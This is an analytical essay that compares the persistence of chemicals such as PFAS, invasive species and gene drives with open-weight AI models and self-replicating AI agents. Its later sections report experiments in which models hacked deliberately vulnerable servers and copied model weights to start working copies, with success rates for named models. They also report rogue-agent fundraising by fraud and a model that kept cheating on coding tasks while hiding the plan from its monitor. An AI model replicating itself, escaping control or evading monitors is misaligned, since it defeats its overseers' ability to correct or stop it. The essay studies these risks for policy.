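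Estimates of a safe dose can also turn out to be far too high. In 2002 West Virginia's drinking-water guideline for PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, was 150 micrograms per litre. The later federal limit was 4 nanograms per litre, 37,500 times lower. Because PFOA does not break down within weeks, water can remain above the new limit long after emissions stop.

Critics of this view point out that sand and water are persistent too. Scheringer and Cousins reply that nearly all organic chemicals are toxic at some dose, and that persistence makes the dose larger and the exposure longer. This is a good answer for chemicals, but it implies that persistence makes harm worse without causing it by itself.

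### The REACH criteria

An annex to *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (REACH) defines two classes of long-lasting chemicals: those that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), and those that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). The second class does not require proof of toxicity.

| Property | PBT | vPvB |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine water | Over 40 days | Over 60 days |
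| Half-life in seawater | Over 60 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine sediment | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | Over 180 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Bioconcentration factor | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Toxicity | Required, for example a long-term no-effect concentration below 0.01 mg/L | Not required |

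A half-life is the time in which half of a substance breaks down, and a substance meets the persistence criterion if it exceeds any one of the listed half-lives. The bioconcentration factor is the concentration in a fish or other aquatic animal divided by the concentration in the surrounding water. Assessors also use expert judgement because the available studies often don't match the criteria exactly.

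In the earlier example, long-term tests of the solvent gave a lowest no-effect concentration of 0.1 mg/L. On that evidence, it isn't toxic enough to be classed as persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), however long it lasts. It could still be very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). If so, the company would have to estimate emissions of the solvent, minimise them and tell customers how to do the same.

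Cousins and colleagues object that these duties may not apply to a very persistent chemical if it doesn't build up in animals. They propose a "P-sufficient" approach, under which high persistence alone would justify regulation. Regulators would phase out non-essential uses first and control emissions from essential ones. In 2023 the European Commission moved partly towards this approach by adding hazard classes for persistent chemicals that move easily through water, but these classes mainly govern labelling.

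### How a stock builds up

Suppose factories release one tonne a day of a chemical with a half-life of 120 days. About 0.58% of the amount in the environment breaks down each day (ln 2 / 120, where ln 2 is about 0.693). At first this is only a few kilograms, so the stock grows. It levels off when the daily loss equals the daily release:

steady stock = daily input × half-life / ln 2 = 1 × 120 / 0.693 ≈ 173 tonnes.

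The same release produces very different stocks if the half-life changes.

| Half-life | Steady stock at 1 tonne a day | Left one year after releases stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2.9 tonnes | Practically none |
| 120 days | 173 tonnes | 21 tonnes |
| 2,000 days | 2,885 tonnes | About 2,540 tonnes |

A chemical that never breaks down accumulates for as long as anyone releases it. A company could therefore pass a risk assessment in its first year and fail it in its tenth without increasing its daily emissions.

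Cousins and colleagues tested this with a simple model of the world's air, surface ocean and soil. With equal emissions, the stock of a chemical with a half-life of 2,000 days grew to more than 500 times that of one with a half-life of two days. The formula would give 1,000 times, but the model also let chemicals escape to places such as the deep ocean. In another run, emissions rose for ten years and then fell to zero over the next ten. The concentration of the long-lived chemical kept rising for more than four years after emissions peaked, so a regulator watching only the concentration might have thought the cuts had failed.

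The decline is taking decades in Lake Superior. *Lake Superior Has Lost over 90% of Its Pesticide HCH Load* estimates that HCH, a family of compounds that includes the insecticide lindane, will remain measurable in the lake until 2040 to 2043, although most of the contamination present in 1986 has gone.

### PFAS: half a century of delay

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a large group of synthetic chemicals with carbon–fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry. Manufacturers use them in jackets, food packaging and coated pans because they repel water and grease. The strong bonds make PFAS durable in these products, but also keep them from breaking down when they reach a river.

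Companies began making PFAS in the late 1940s. Scientists found organic fluorine in human blood in 1968, but large-scale research started only in the 2000s. Ignorance explains at most part of the delay, since Cousins and colleagues quote an internal document from the 1980s in which the manufacturer 3M called stability, build-up in the body and biological activity "a potentially troublesome combination". After 3M acted on PFOS, one of the best-known PFAS, in 2000–2002, levels in people began to fall, but levels in the environment and wildlife still showed no clear trend when Cousins and colleagues wrote in 2019.

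Banning one chemical at a time can lead to regrettable substitution, in which a company replaces a restricted chemical with a similar one that turns out to be harmful too. DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, a related compound that also resists breakdown. Researchers later found GenX in a North Carolina river that supplies drinking water. Bisphenol S, which replaced bisphenol A in some products, has a similar toxicity profile, according to *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*. According to *The Dose Makes the Poison*, manufacturers followed persistent chlorine compounds with bromine compounds, which regulators later also classified as persistent pollutants.

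*The high persistence of PFAS is sufficient for their management* (Cousins, DeWitt and colleagues, 2020) argues for regulating PFAS as one class because nearly all of them either don't break down or turn into other PFAS that don't, even though they differ in toxicity and use. Only a very small share of the roughly 9,000 compounds have public toxicity data, so a regulator who assessed each one separately would probably never finish. But a class-wide ban also covers compounds that may be fairly harmless and uses that have no good substitute.

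### The EU restriction in late 2026

In 2023, five countries (Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden) proposed an almost complete ban on about 10,000 PFAS. ECHA's two scientific committees have now finished evaluating the proposal, nearly five and a half years after the formal process began (Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*).

The risk committee gave its final opinion in March 2026. White & Case's *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* reports the committee's reasoning that the risk increases with continued use because PFAS already released build up in the environment. This follows the stock calculation. Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* reports that the committee favoured a full ban from a scientific viewpoint.

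The socio-economic committee adopted its opinion on 19 November. It supports a ban with exemptions for particular uses and considers 18 months a generally suitable transition period (Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026)). It didn't examine eight sectors in detail, including military applications and some medical ones, and recommends exempting them temporarily until they have been examined. As of early December 2026, the ban is not yet law because the Commission still has to draft the restriction and member states have to vote on it.

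Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports heavy lobbying for exemptions. Drug companies have warned that they will move production abroad without lasting exemptions. Several governments that want a ban cite a Commission estimate that dealing with releases at source would save €110 billion by 2040, while treating polluted water would cost more than €1 trillion. The EU's auditors have criticised the slow pace. They found that companies hadn't registered most PFAS and that a third of EU countries carried out no checks (dpa-AFX, *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor*, 2026).

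### Weights that nobody can withdraw

Open weights last for a different reason than persistent chemicals do. Individual copies disappear when disks fail or people delete files, but anyone who still has a copy can make another perfect one.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give a figure of more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Suppose that each download created one copy and that people deleted half of the copies within four months. The stock formula would then give

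3 million × 4 / 0.693 ≈ 17.3 million copies.

The true figure could be much lower, since automated systems may download the same model repeatedly, or higher, since people can pass copies on. If Hugging Face removed the model and nobody shared it, the stock in this example would fall to about 2 million in a year. That would be good progress for a chemical, but someone could put the model back online from a single surviving copy.

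GPT-4o, by contrast, is a hosted model, so when an April 2025 update made it flatter users excessively, OpenAI was able to go back to an earlier version.

Users of open weights can train away a model's refusals, and they can also leave out a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models altered to disable safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These cases show that misuse happens, but not how often people use the altered text models to do harm.

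A release of model weights has to be safe in forms that the developer didn't make. REACH similarly requires assessors to consider what a chemical turns into as it degrades. The flame retardant deca-BDE, for example, counts as very persistent partly because it forms other long-lasting compounds. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the original model and for possible modified versions, including maliciously altered ones. If a developer discovers an unacceptable risk after release, the framework relies on responses from the wider ecosystem, because the developer can't withdraw the model.

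A rule against one named model could also lead to regrettable substitution, since users could switch to a renamed model derived from it or a similar model from another company. A class-wide rule could cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, but evaluators would have to test each model for that ability, whereas chemists can recognise PFAS by their structure.

### Can developers make weights less persistent?

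Scheringer and Cousins want chemists to design products that break down harmlessly after use. Developers have no reliable way to do this with open weights. They could make the software check an expiry date, but a user could delete the check.

Developers can instead try to reduce the hazard before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which such filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. In one, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Another study found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for general behavior such as refusing harmful requests. It may not suit cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

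### How far open models trail closed ones

Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also puts the gap at less than a year and says it has shortened. These estimates rest on evidence from 2025 or earlier, so they are only a rough guide to the gap in late 2026.

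The gap can be much smaller for a particular ability. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

The lag between hosted models and downloadable equivalents gives regulators some advance notice, which they didn't have with PFAS. If a hosted model gains a dangerous ability, evaluators can study it and defenders can prepare before anyone can download an equivalent. But the notice may last less than a year, and the EU's formal process on PFAS took more than five years to get through the scientific evaluation. A government that started its assessment only after the hosted model appeared would probably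 finish too late.

### What the pollution comparison leaves out

Weights do nothing until someone runs them, and a large model needs suitable hardware to run. Cloud companies can refuse to host a dangerous model, and police can pursue someone who uses one for a crime. Neither measure works against a pollutant already in the groundwater. Both become weaker when a model needs little hardware. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, for example, to run on a single high-end chip.

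An old model becomes less powerful relative to newer models and defences. A model that writes convincing scam emails may achieve little once filters can catch them, and one that finds flaws in software becomes less useful to attackers as owners fix the flaws. But if a model could give real help with making a pathogen, that help would be just as useful in ten years, unless vaccines, monitoring or controls on laboratory supplies had improved. People can also make an old model more capable by giving it better tools or training it further.

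A model can be useful wherever someone has a copy, whereas PFAS can be useful in a jacket or a medical device but do no good in a river. Researchers can inspect and alter open weights directly, which customers of a hosted model generally can't do, and the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. The International AI Safety Report's 2025 update adds that closed developers often adopt techniques from open-weight work.

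For many users, persistence is an advantage. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to a supplier, and the supplier can't withdraw the model. A scientist can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. *Persistence Assessment of Chemicals* points out that some applications of chemicals also depend on persistence.

### Should developers release the weights?

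Supporters of open release argue that it spreads power more widely. If only a few companies control the best models, those companies decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. Start-ups can build on open weights without asking a competitor for access, and outsiders can check a developer's claims. Supporters also point out that criminals often have other tools, so a release may add little risk.

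A national ban on publishing model weights would also have limited effect while developers in other countries kept publishing them. Some Western countries began to restrict polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of persistent industrial chemicals, in the late 1970s, but other countries kept making and using them. An American ban on open release wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights that Americans could download.

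Those who favour restrictions reply that a benefit which will arrive anyway can wait, because a harmful release can't be undone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that open weights are valuable for research and innovation, but that harm is harder to mitigate because the weights can't be recalled. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach in which developers release a model if they can meet specific, testable safety criteria and delay it if they can't. It says that a model which nobody can release safely should not be released at all.

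If releasing a model "safely" meant ruling out every possible misuse, developers could release almost nothing. A narrower test, limited to a few abilities that could contribute to mass harm, is easier to defend because most models would pass and the public would keep most of the benefits of openness.

For the remaining models, a regulator could borrow the distinction between essential and non-essential uses of persistent chemicals and ask whether a benefit requires publishing the weights. For much of the safety research, a developer could give the weights only to vetted laboratories, although every extra copy increases the risk of theft. Vetted access would do less for competition, because the developer would still decide who got the model. For a model that could plausibly lead to mass casualties, the loss of competition would probably be worth accepting.

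### What a persistence criterion for AI would measure

AI has no obvious equivalent of a half-life in soil. A regulator could measure at least four different things:

| Measure | How to estimate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the files | Count the sites and organisations that hold copies | Almost every popular open model would count as persistent |
| Continued use | See how long monthly downloads take to fall by half | Private use is invisible, and harmful use may be rare |
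| Durability of safeguards | Measure the data, computing and skill needed to remove them | New methods may make removal cheaper |
| Duration of added danger | Estimate when defences or other tools will make the model's help unimportant | The answer is a forecast and differs between threats |

The durability of safeguards would be the easiest to test in a standard way. Evaluators could give every model the same fine-tuning attack and record how much effort it took to remove the safeguards. The results wouldn't predict what every attacker could do, but chemical half-lives have a similar limitation. *Assessing the Persistence and Mobility of Organic Substances to Protect Freshwater Resources* explains that they vary with temperature, oxygen and soil conditions, yet laboratory values are still useful for ranking substances. A safeguard test would at least show which models have safeguards that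 a novice could remove in an afternoon.

How long a model adds danger matters more to a release decision than how long its weights last. A model that finds a few unknown software flaws might be dangerous for months, until system owners install the fixes, while one that helps make a pathogen might be dangerous for decades. Both sets of weights could last equally long, so counting copies wouldn't distinguish between them.

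The P-sufficient approach would therefore be a poor rule for AI. It is workable for chemicals partly because only a small share of chemicals on the market are highly persistent, whereas almost any open-weight model can remain available indefinitely, including a harmless one that only sorts photographs. A better rule would accept less doubt about a model's safety the more persistent its release would be. If tests can't settle whether a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, a provider might still offer it as a hosted service with strong safeguards and keep testing, but a regulator could treat the same result as a reason to postpone publishing the weights.

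## Releases that spread: gene flow, gene drives and AI that copies itself

Unlike downloaded weights, organisms and self-propagating AI can multiply without anyone's help. The number initially released may therefore matter less than whether they multiply faster than they disappear.

### From introduction to harm

Biologists usually divide an invasion by a new species into four stages, which are introduction, establishment, spread and harm. Australia's cane toads went through all four. In 1935 scientists brought about 100 toads from Hawaii to Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads became established, meaning they bred in the wild, and have since spread across much of northern Australia. They did little to control the beetles, and many native predators have died from eating the poisonous toads.

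Most introduced species never become pests. In 1996 the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed a rough "tens rule" that about one in ten imported species escapes into the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. The rule underestimates the risk for some groups. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found in 2005 that about half of the vertebrates people had introduced between Europe and North America became established.

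GMO assessors work through much the same stages. Under the EU's 2001 directive, a developer must consider whether a modified plant is likely to be more persistent in fields or more invasive in natural habitats than the plant it came from. The developer must also consider gene flow, the movement of genes into other populations, usually in pollen. A gene can spread this way even if the crop can't survive outside a field.

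What happens next depends partly on whether the gene helps wild plants. The ecologist Allison Snow and colleagues tested this in 2003 with wild sunflowers that carried a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), which makes a protein that kills certain insects. At a site in Nebraska, where insects were damaging the flower heads, plants with the gene produced 55% more seeds than plants without it. At a site in Colorado, the difference was much smaller. An assessor therefore can't use a gene's DNA alone to judge how far it will spread, because that also depends on the local insects.

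### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new individuals each individual produces before it dies or someone removes it. If R is below 1, the population shrinks and eventually disappears. If R is above 1, the population grows on average, but a small one can still die out by chance.

Suppose that the number of copies each parent leaves follows a geometric distribution, in which leaving none is the most likely result and larger numbers become steadily less likely. If R is 1.2, the chance that a parent leaves no copies at all is 1/(1 + R), or about 45%. Let *q* be the chance that the whole line descended from one individual eventually dies out. For that to happen, the line from each of its offspring has to die out too, which for this distribution gives

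q = 1 / (1 + R − Rq).

When R is above 1, the solution is q = 1/R. With R = 1.2, one introduction dies out with probability 1/1.2, or about 83%. The chance that twenty independent introductions all die out is (1/1.2)^20, or about 2.6%.

| R | One introduction dies out | All of twenty die out | Share of new individuals that controls must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 95% | 38% | More than 5% |
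| 1.2 | 83% | 2.6% | More than 17% |
| 2 | 50% | About one in a million | More than 50% |

A regulator who sees several releases fail should therefore not conclude that the next one is safe. The last column is more encouraging, because controls can work without catching every individual, as long as they bring R below 1 and keep it there.

R depends on the place as well as the organism, so the same plant can have an R of 2 beside an irrigation ditch and 0.1 in dry grassland. The calculation for twenty introductions also assumes that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. But one hard winter could kill all twenty, and one software update could block twenty copies of a program that all rely on the same flaw.

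### Gene drives

A parent normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that a parent passes to more than half of its offspring. The best-known kind carries instructions for an enzyme that cuts DNA. When an animal inherits the drive from one parent, the enzyme cuts the matching place on the chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so the animal has two copies and nearly all its offspring inherit one.

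Suppose the drive makes up 1% of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population, always copies itself successfully and doesn't harm its carriers. If the mosquitoes mate at random, a mosquito passes on the ordinary version only if both of its parents gave it that version. The ordinary version's share is therefore squared each generation, falling from 0.99 to 0.98 and then to 0.96. After seven generations the drive makes up 72% of the copies, and after ten it makes up more than 99.9%. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1%.

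A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers, which is why researchers hope to use one against malaria. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported a drive that sterilizes female mosquitoes carrying two copies. It wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. Earlier drives had stalled because some mosquitoes had mutations at the cutting site that blocked the enzyme. The Imperial team chose a site where most such mutations would also make a female sterile, so resistant insects could not easily take over.

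A drive like this is self-sustaining, because it keeps spreading after people stop releasing insects. Self-limiting designs die out without further releases. In 2021 the company Oxitec released male mosquitoes in the Florida Keys with a gene that kills their daughters. Their sons survive but pass the gene to only half of their offspring, so it disappears unless the company keeps releasing more. Threshold drives fall between these two designs and spread only if they start out common enough. If a few insects stray into a neighboring population, the drive should die out there.

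In 2016 the US National Academies, in *Gene Drives on the Horizon*, proposed five phases of testing: preparation, laboratory work, field research, staged release and surveillance after release. Researchers would need enough evidence from each phase to justify moving to the next. The committee thought there wasn't yet enough evidence to justify releasing any drive into the environment, although it supported laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials. But even a small field trial of a self-sustaining drive could become a full release.

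Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the parts separately. Target Malaria, a research group that hopes to use drives in Africa, began its field work in Burkina Faso in 2019 by releasing sterile male mosquitoes with no drive. (The government halted the project in August 2025.) Laboratories also use split drives, in which the cutting enzyme and the rest of the drive are on different chromosomes, so the drive can't spread indefinitely by itself.

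An agent that relies on a hosted model resembles a split drive, because part of what it needs isn't copied with it. The agent's program may copy itself to a new computer, but the model stays on the provider's servers, and every copy stops working when the provider closes the account. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can copy the model too, so its copies can run without the provider.

### What AI systems have done in tests

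Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves. Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, led one of the first tests of the whole process, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The team gave 32 AI systems a simple instruction to copy themselves to another device. Almost all the models had open weights, because a copy that still depended on a company's server would not have been separate from the original. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy ran independently and answered requests.

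Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. Larger models generally did better, with success rates rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are imprecise, since one success in ten trials is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The main limitation is that the systems already had access to the target device, so they didn't have to break in or rent a computer.

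The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a wider range of skills separately in RepliBench, published in April 2025. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining money, computers and a model's weights, setting up copies and keeping them running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. This is a generous measure, because a system that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts will meet it. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the model met it in nine groups. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that kept running reliably.

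AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gave the best models of 2025 a success rate of about 60% on its replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. AISI still considered replication unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen no model attempt it spontaneously. Success on separate tasks doesn't show that a system can do them all in sequence. If copying required five steps and a model had a 60% chance of completing each, it would have only about an 8% chance of completing all five.

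In a third study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) did test the steps together. They told agents to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. The server had one flaw that was deliberately easy to exploit, and no other defences. Success again meant that the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Runs in which it refused | Runs in which it tried | Working copies |
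|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 77 | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 11 | 48 | 16 (33%) |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, and their results measure skill at installing a model on a hacked machine. The refusals offer less protection than they appear to, because users can train an open-weight model to stop refusing. Developers have released much stronger models since the experiment, so the best current systems would probably do better against the same servers.

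Air and colleagues also checked whether copies could make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B, 9% of the second-generation attempts and 6% of the third-generation ones succeeded. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a computer in Canada with one instruction and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had set up the machines, each with a flaw to find, and stopped the experiment after three copies.

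### Surviving outside a test

These experiments measure ability under favourable conditions, so a high success rate doesn't mean that R would exceed 1 on the internet. For AI, R is roughly the number of machines that each copy attacks before somebody removes it, multiplied by the chance that an attack produces another working copy. If that chance is 6%, as it was in the third generation, each copy has to attack at least 17 machines before somebody removes it for R to exceed 1. If the chance is 33%, it has to attack at least four. Both figures assume that every target is as easy to attack as those in the experiments.

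Real targets would be harder to find as well as to enter. Qwen3.6-27B needed a specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Qwen3.5-122B used two chips, each more powerful than that. An ordinary computer worm can run on almost any office machine, but computers with suitable AI chips are much rarer, and their owners are likely to notice when a chip they pay for by the hour becomes busy. Copying tens of gigabytes of weights is also easier to detect than copying a small program.

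An AI system could instead rent computers, but it would need money and an account. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, running one chip all month costs about $1,440. In 2024 METR examined how rogue AI agents might earn such sums, including through email fraud, and found no decisive barrier to their replicating on a large scale. It considered agents more capable than any that existed then. A shortage of money alone is therefore not a dependable safeguard, though METR did not show that an agent could keep paying its bills while banks, cloud companies and the police looked for it.

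Another reason for caution is that some of the successful models in Pan's results had only 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer, which greatly increases the number of possible hosts. For now these small models are much weaker at breaking into other machines. A small model with better hacking skills would be worrying because it could both break into machines and run on many more of them.

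Companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for its ASL-3 protections, then made it a checkpoint for further review, and in 2026 removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI also moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Other thresholds, such as those for hacking, may cover much of the same danger, but a hacking test doesn't measure how long copies would survive, and R depends on that as much as on the break-in.

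### Could a large population behave differently from a small one?

Some animals do better in groups. In 1932 Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish in water containing a toxic form of silver survived longer together than alone. In a strong form of this Allee effect, a population below a certain size shrinks and one above it grows. Threshold gene drives behave similarly, and their designers regard the threshold as a safety feature because accidental releases are usually small.

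Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use the same mathematics to describe a possible danger. They imagine *N* agents that work together to obtain computers and set up more agents. During each round, a successful attempt adds κ (kappa) new agents for every existing one, while a fraction μ (mu) of the existing agents run out of money or get shut down. If *p*(*N*) is the chance that the joint attempt succeeds, the expected change in one round is

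N × [κ × p(N) − μ].

The population grows when *p*(*N*) is above μ/κ. If the agents work independently, the chance of success doesn't depend on how many there are, so a large population has no advantage. If they share discoveries, the chance can increase with *N*. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the population reduces the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^−β.

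Here *p*₀ is the success rate in a test with *N*₀ agents, and β (beta) measures how much cooperation helps. In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs 20% to grow, and β is 0.035. A developer who tested 16 agents would see a population bound to shrink, but above about 463 agents the same model would produce a growing one.

The result depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for this task. The threshold would fall to about 86 agents if β were 0.07, but would be about 13,400 if β were 0.0175. Laboratories would therefore need very precise tests to know whether a planned deployment was on the safe side of the threshold.

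The model also leaves out things that would slow growth. It assumes that agents don't run short of computers to take over and that defenders remove the same fraction of a large population as of a small one, but ten thousand unauthorised agents would probably attract much more attention than ten. It also makes the strong assumption that one successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the existing number, but a stolen account might support 50 more agents whether 100 or 10,000 were looking for it. With enough such limits, the population might stop growing soon after it passed the threshold, or the threshold might not exist.

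Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and don't claim that any current population is near a threshold. Despite these objections, they are right that developers are deploying agents in much larger groups than they test. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka propose increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and measuring how success changes at each step. This would avoid the mistake of creeping bentgrass's developers, who relied on small trials before a large planting.

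*The Ecology of AI Risk*, by Geist, Meyer and colleagues from RAND and elsewhere (2026), uses standard models of populations and ecosystems to derive three indicators intended as practical measures of risk. Ecologists test such indicators against decades of counts of fish, insects and trees. No comparable record exists for self-propagating AI, so the indicators for AI will be difficult to check before they are needed.

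### Breeding, wild evolution and selection for escape

Populations can also evolve as they grow. This happens when individuals differ, pass on their differences, and leave different numbers of offspring because of them. The cane toads have evolved this way. Ben Phillips and colleagues reported in 2006 that toads at the front of the invasion had longer legs and that the front was advancing about five times as fast as in its early decades. The fastest toads reached new territory first and bred with one another there.

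Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *PNAS* (April 2026) that AI systems may soon be able to evolve too. In their "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems to copy, as farmers choose which cows to breed. In their "ecosystem" scenario, the systems that copy themselves most successfully become the most common, whether or not anyone wants them. Computer simulations of the ecosystem kind have repeatedly produced cheats and parasites, even from very simple programs.

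*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that any imperfect limit on reproduction will favour the variants best able to escape it, as pesticides favour resistant insects. The researchers think breeding is less safe for AI than for livestock because farmers selected cows for milk and docility, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which may help it avoid control. They conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and complete.

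An experiment at OpenAI gives this argument some support. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues reported on a model that cheated at programming tasks and often mentioned its plan to cheat in its written reasoning. When they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it largely stopped mentioning the plan but continued to cheat. People controlled every step, so the process resembled selective breeding rather than evolution in the wild, but the training still favoured behaviour that got past an imperfect monitor.

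The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that wild evolution of AI would be dangerous but doubts that it is close. He and Simon Friederich had argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI would be dangerous if it went "feral" and reproduced without supervision, but that present systems are closer to domesticated animals. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds that developers have made chess programs far stronger than any human without making them harder to control. He says people are still choosing the traits they want even when different users modify open-weight models for different purposes. He expects any contest with feral AI to resemble the one with computer viruses, which has lasted for decades without either side winning for good.

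Boudry's chess example is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with internet access can do almost anything a programmer can. His argument about domestication is stronger. A criminal who trains a model to evade filters is selecting for a dangerous trait, but the model doesn't spread unless people keep copying it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge complex AI only by its visible behavior and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cite the experiments by Pan and Air as evidence that wild evolution is becoming possible, and they invoke the precautionary principle. Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution ignores what people lose by going without a technology, but he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. Both sides therefore support this ban, which is the rule that matters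 most here, but they disagree about how soon it will be needed.

Control doesn't always have to be perfect to stop something that spreads. The smallpox vaccine didn't reach everyone or always work, but health workers eradicated the disease in the 1970s because they kept R, the average number of new cases each case causes, below 1 for long enough. Imperfect control is dangerous when the population keeps growing or lasts long enough to adapt. If R is 0.5, one introduced individual leads to an average of two in total, including itself, before the population dies out. If R is 0.95, the average is 20, which gives a useful mutation ten times as many chances to appear.

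Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess before a system's release whether it could evolve. Regulators would check whether it can copy itself, whether the copies inherit its instructions or memories, how the copies can vary, what determines which ones survive, and what access they have to outside computers. Developers would also keep records of each version's ancestry. These records would be useful for systems that companies run themselves, but they would be much less complete for open-weight models that other people modify, and there would be none for an agent that had escaped.

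### How farmers slowed resistance

Bt crops are a good test of the claim that imperfect control defeats itself, because scientists predicted insect resistance before farmers planted them. In the United States, regulators required growers to plant part of their land with ordinary crops as a refuge, where insects with no resistance to the Bt toxin could survive.

Leaving some pests alive can slow the spread of resistance because of how insects inherit it. Suppose a caterpillar survives the toxin only if it gets a resistance gene from both parents, and one in a million does. Out of 100 million caterpillars in a region planted entirely with Bt cotton, about 100 survive. They can mate only with one another, so all their offspring are resistant. If 20% of the land is a refuge, about 80 resistant insects emerge from the Bt fields and 20 million ordinary ones from the refuge. Nearly every resistant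 insect then mates with an ordinary one, and the toxin can still kill their offspring.

The clearest comparison comes from the pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton. Farmers in Arizona generally planted their refuges, and the insect remained susceptible to Bt cotton for more than a decade. They later combined Bt cotton with releases of sterile moths, and in 2018 the US government declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas. In India many farmers ignored the refuge requirement. Resistance to the original Bt cotton was widespread there by about 2010, and the insect later overcame a version with two toxins. India also had a longer growing season and different cotton hybrids, so the refuges probably don't explain the whole difference.

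The strategy works less well when its biological assumptions fail. Western corn rootworm, a beetle, developed resistance to Bt maize in Iowa within several years, even though American rules required refuges. The maize didn't make enough toxin to kill nearly all the insects with only one copy of a resistance gene. Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues reviewed 77 studies in 2013 and found that five of 13 major pests had become resistant in at least some places. They also found that refuges had delayed resistance most where resistance genes were rare and protected only insects with two copies.

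Bt crops therefore support Müller and colleagues' warning that controls create pressure for escape, but they also show that a well-designed control can delay escape for many years. AI developers can't copy the refuge itself, because it relies on insects mating. A regulator that left some unauthorised copies of an AI alone wouldn't find the evasive ones any easier to catch.

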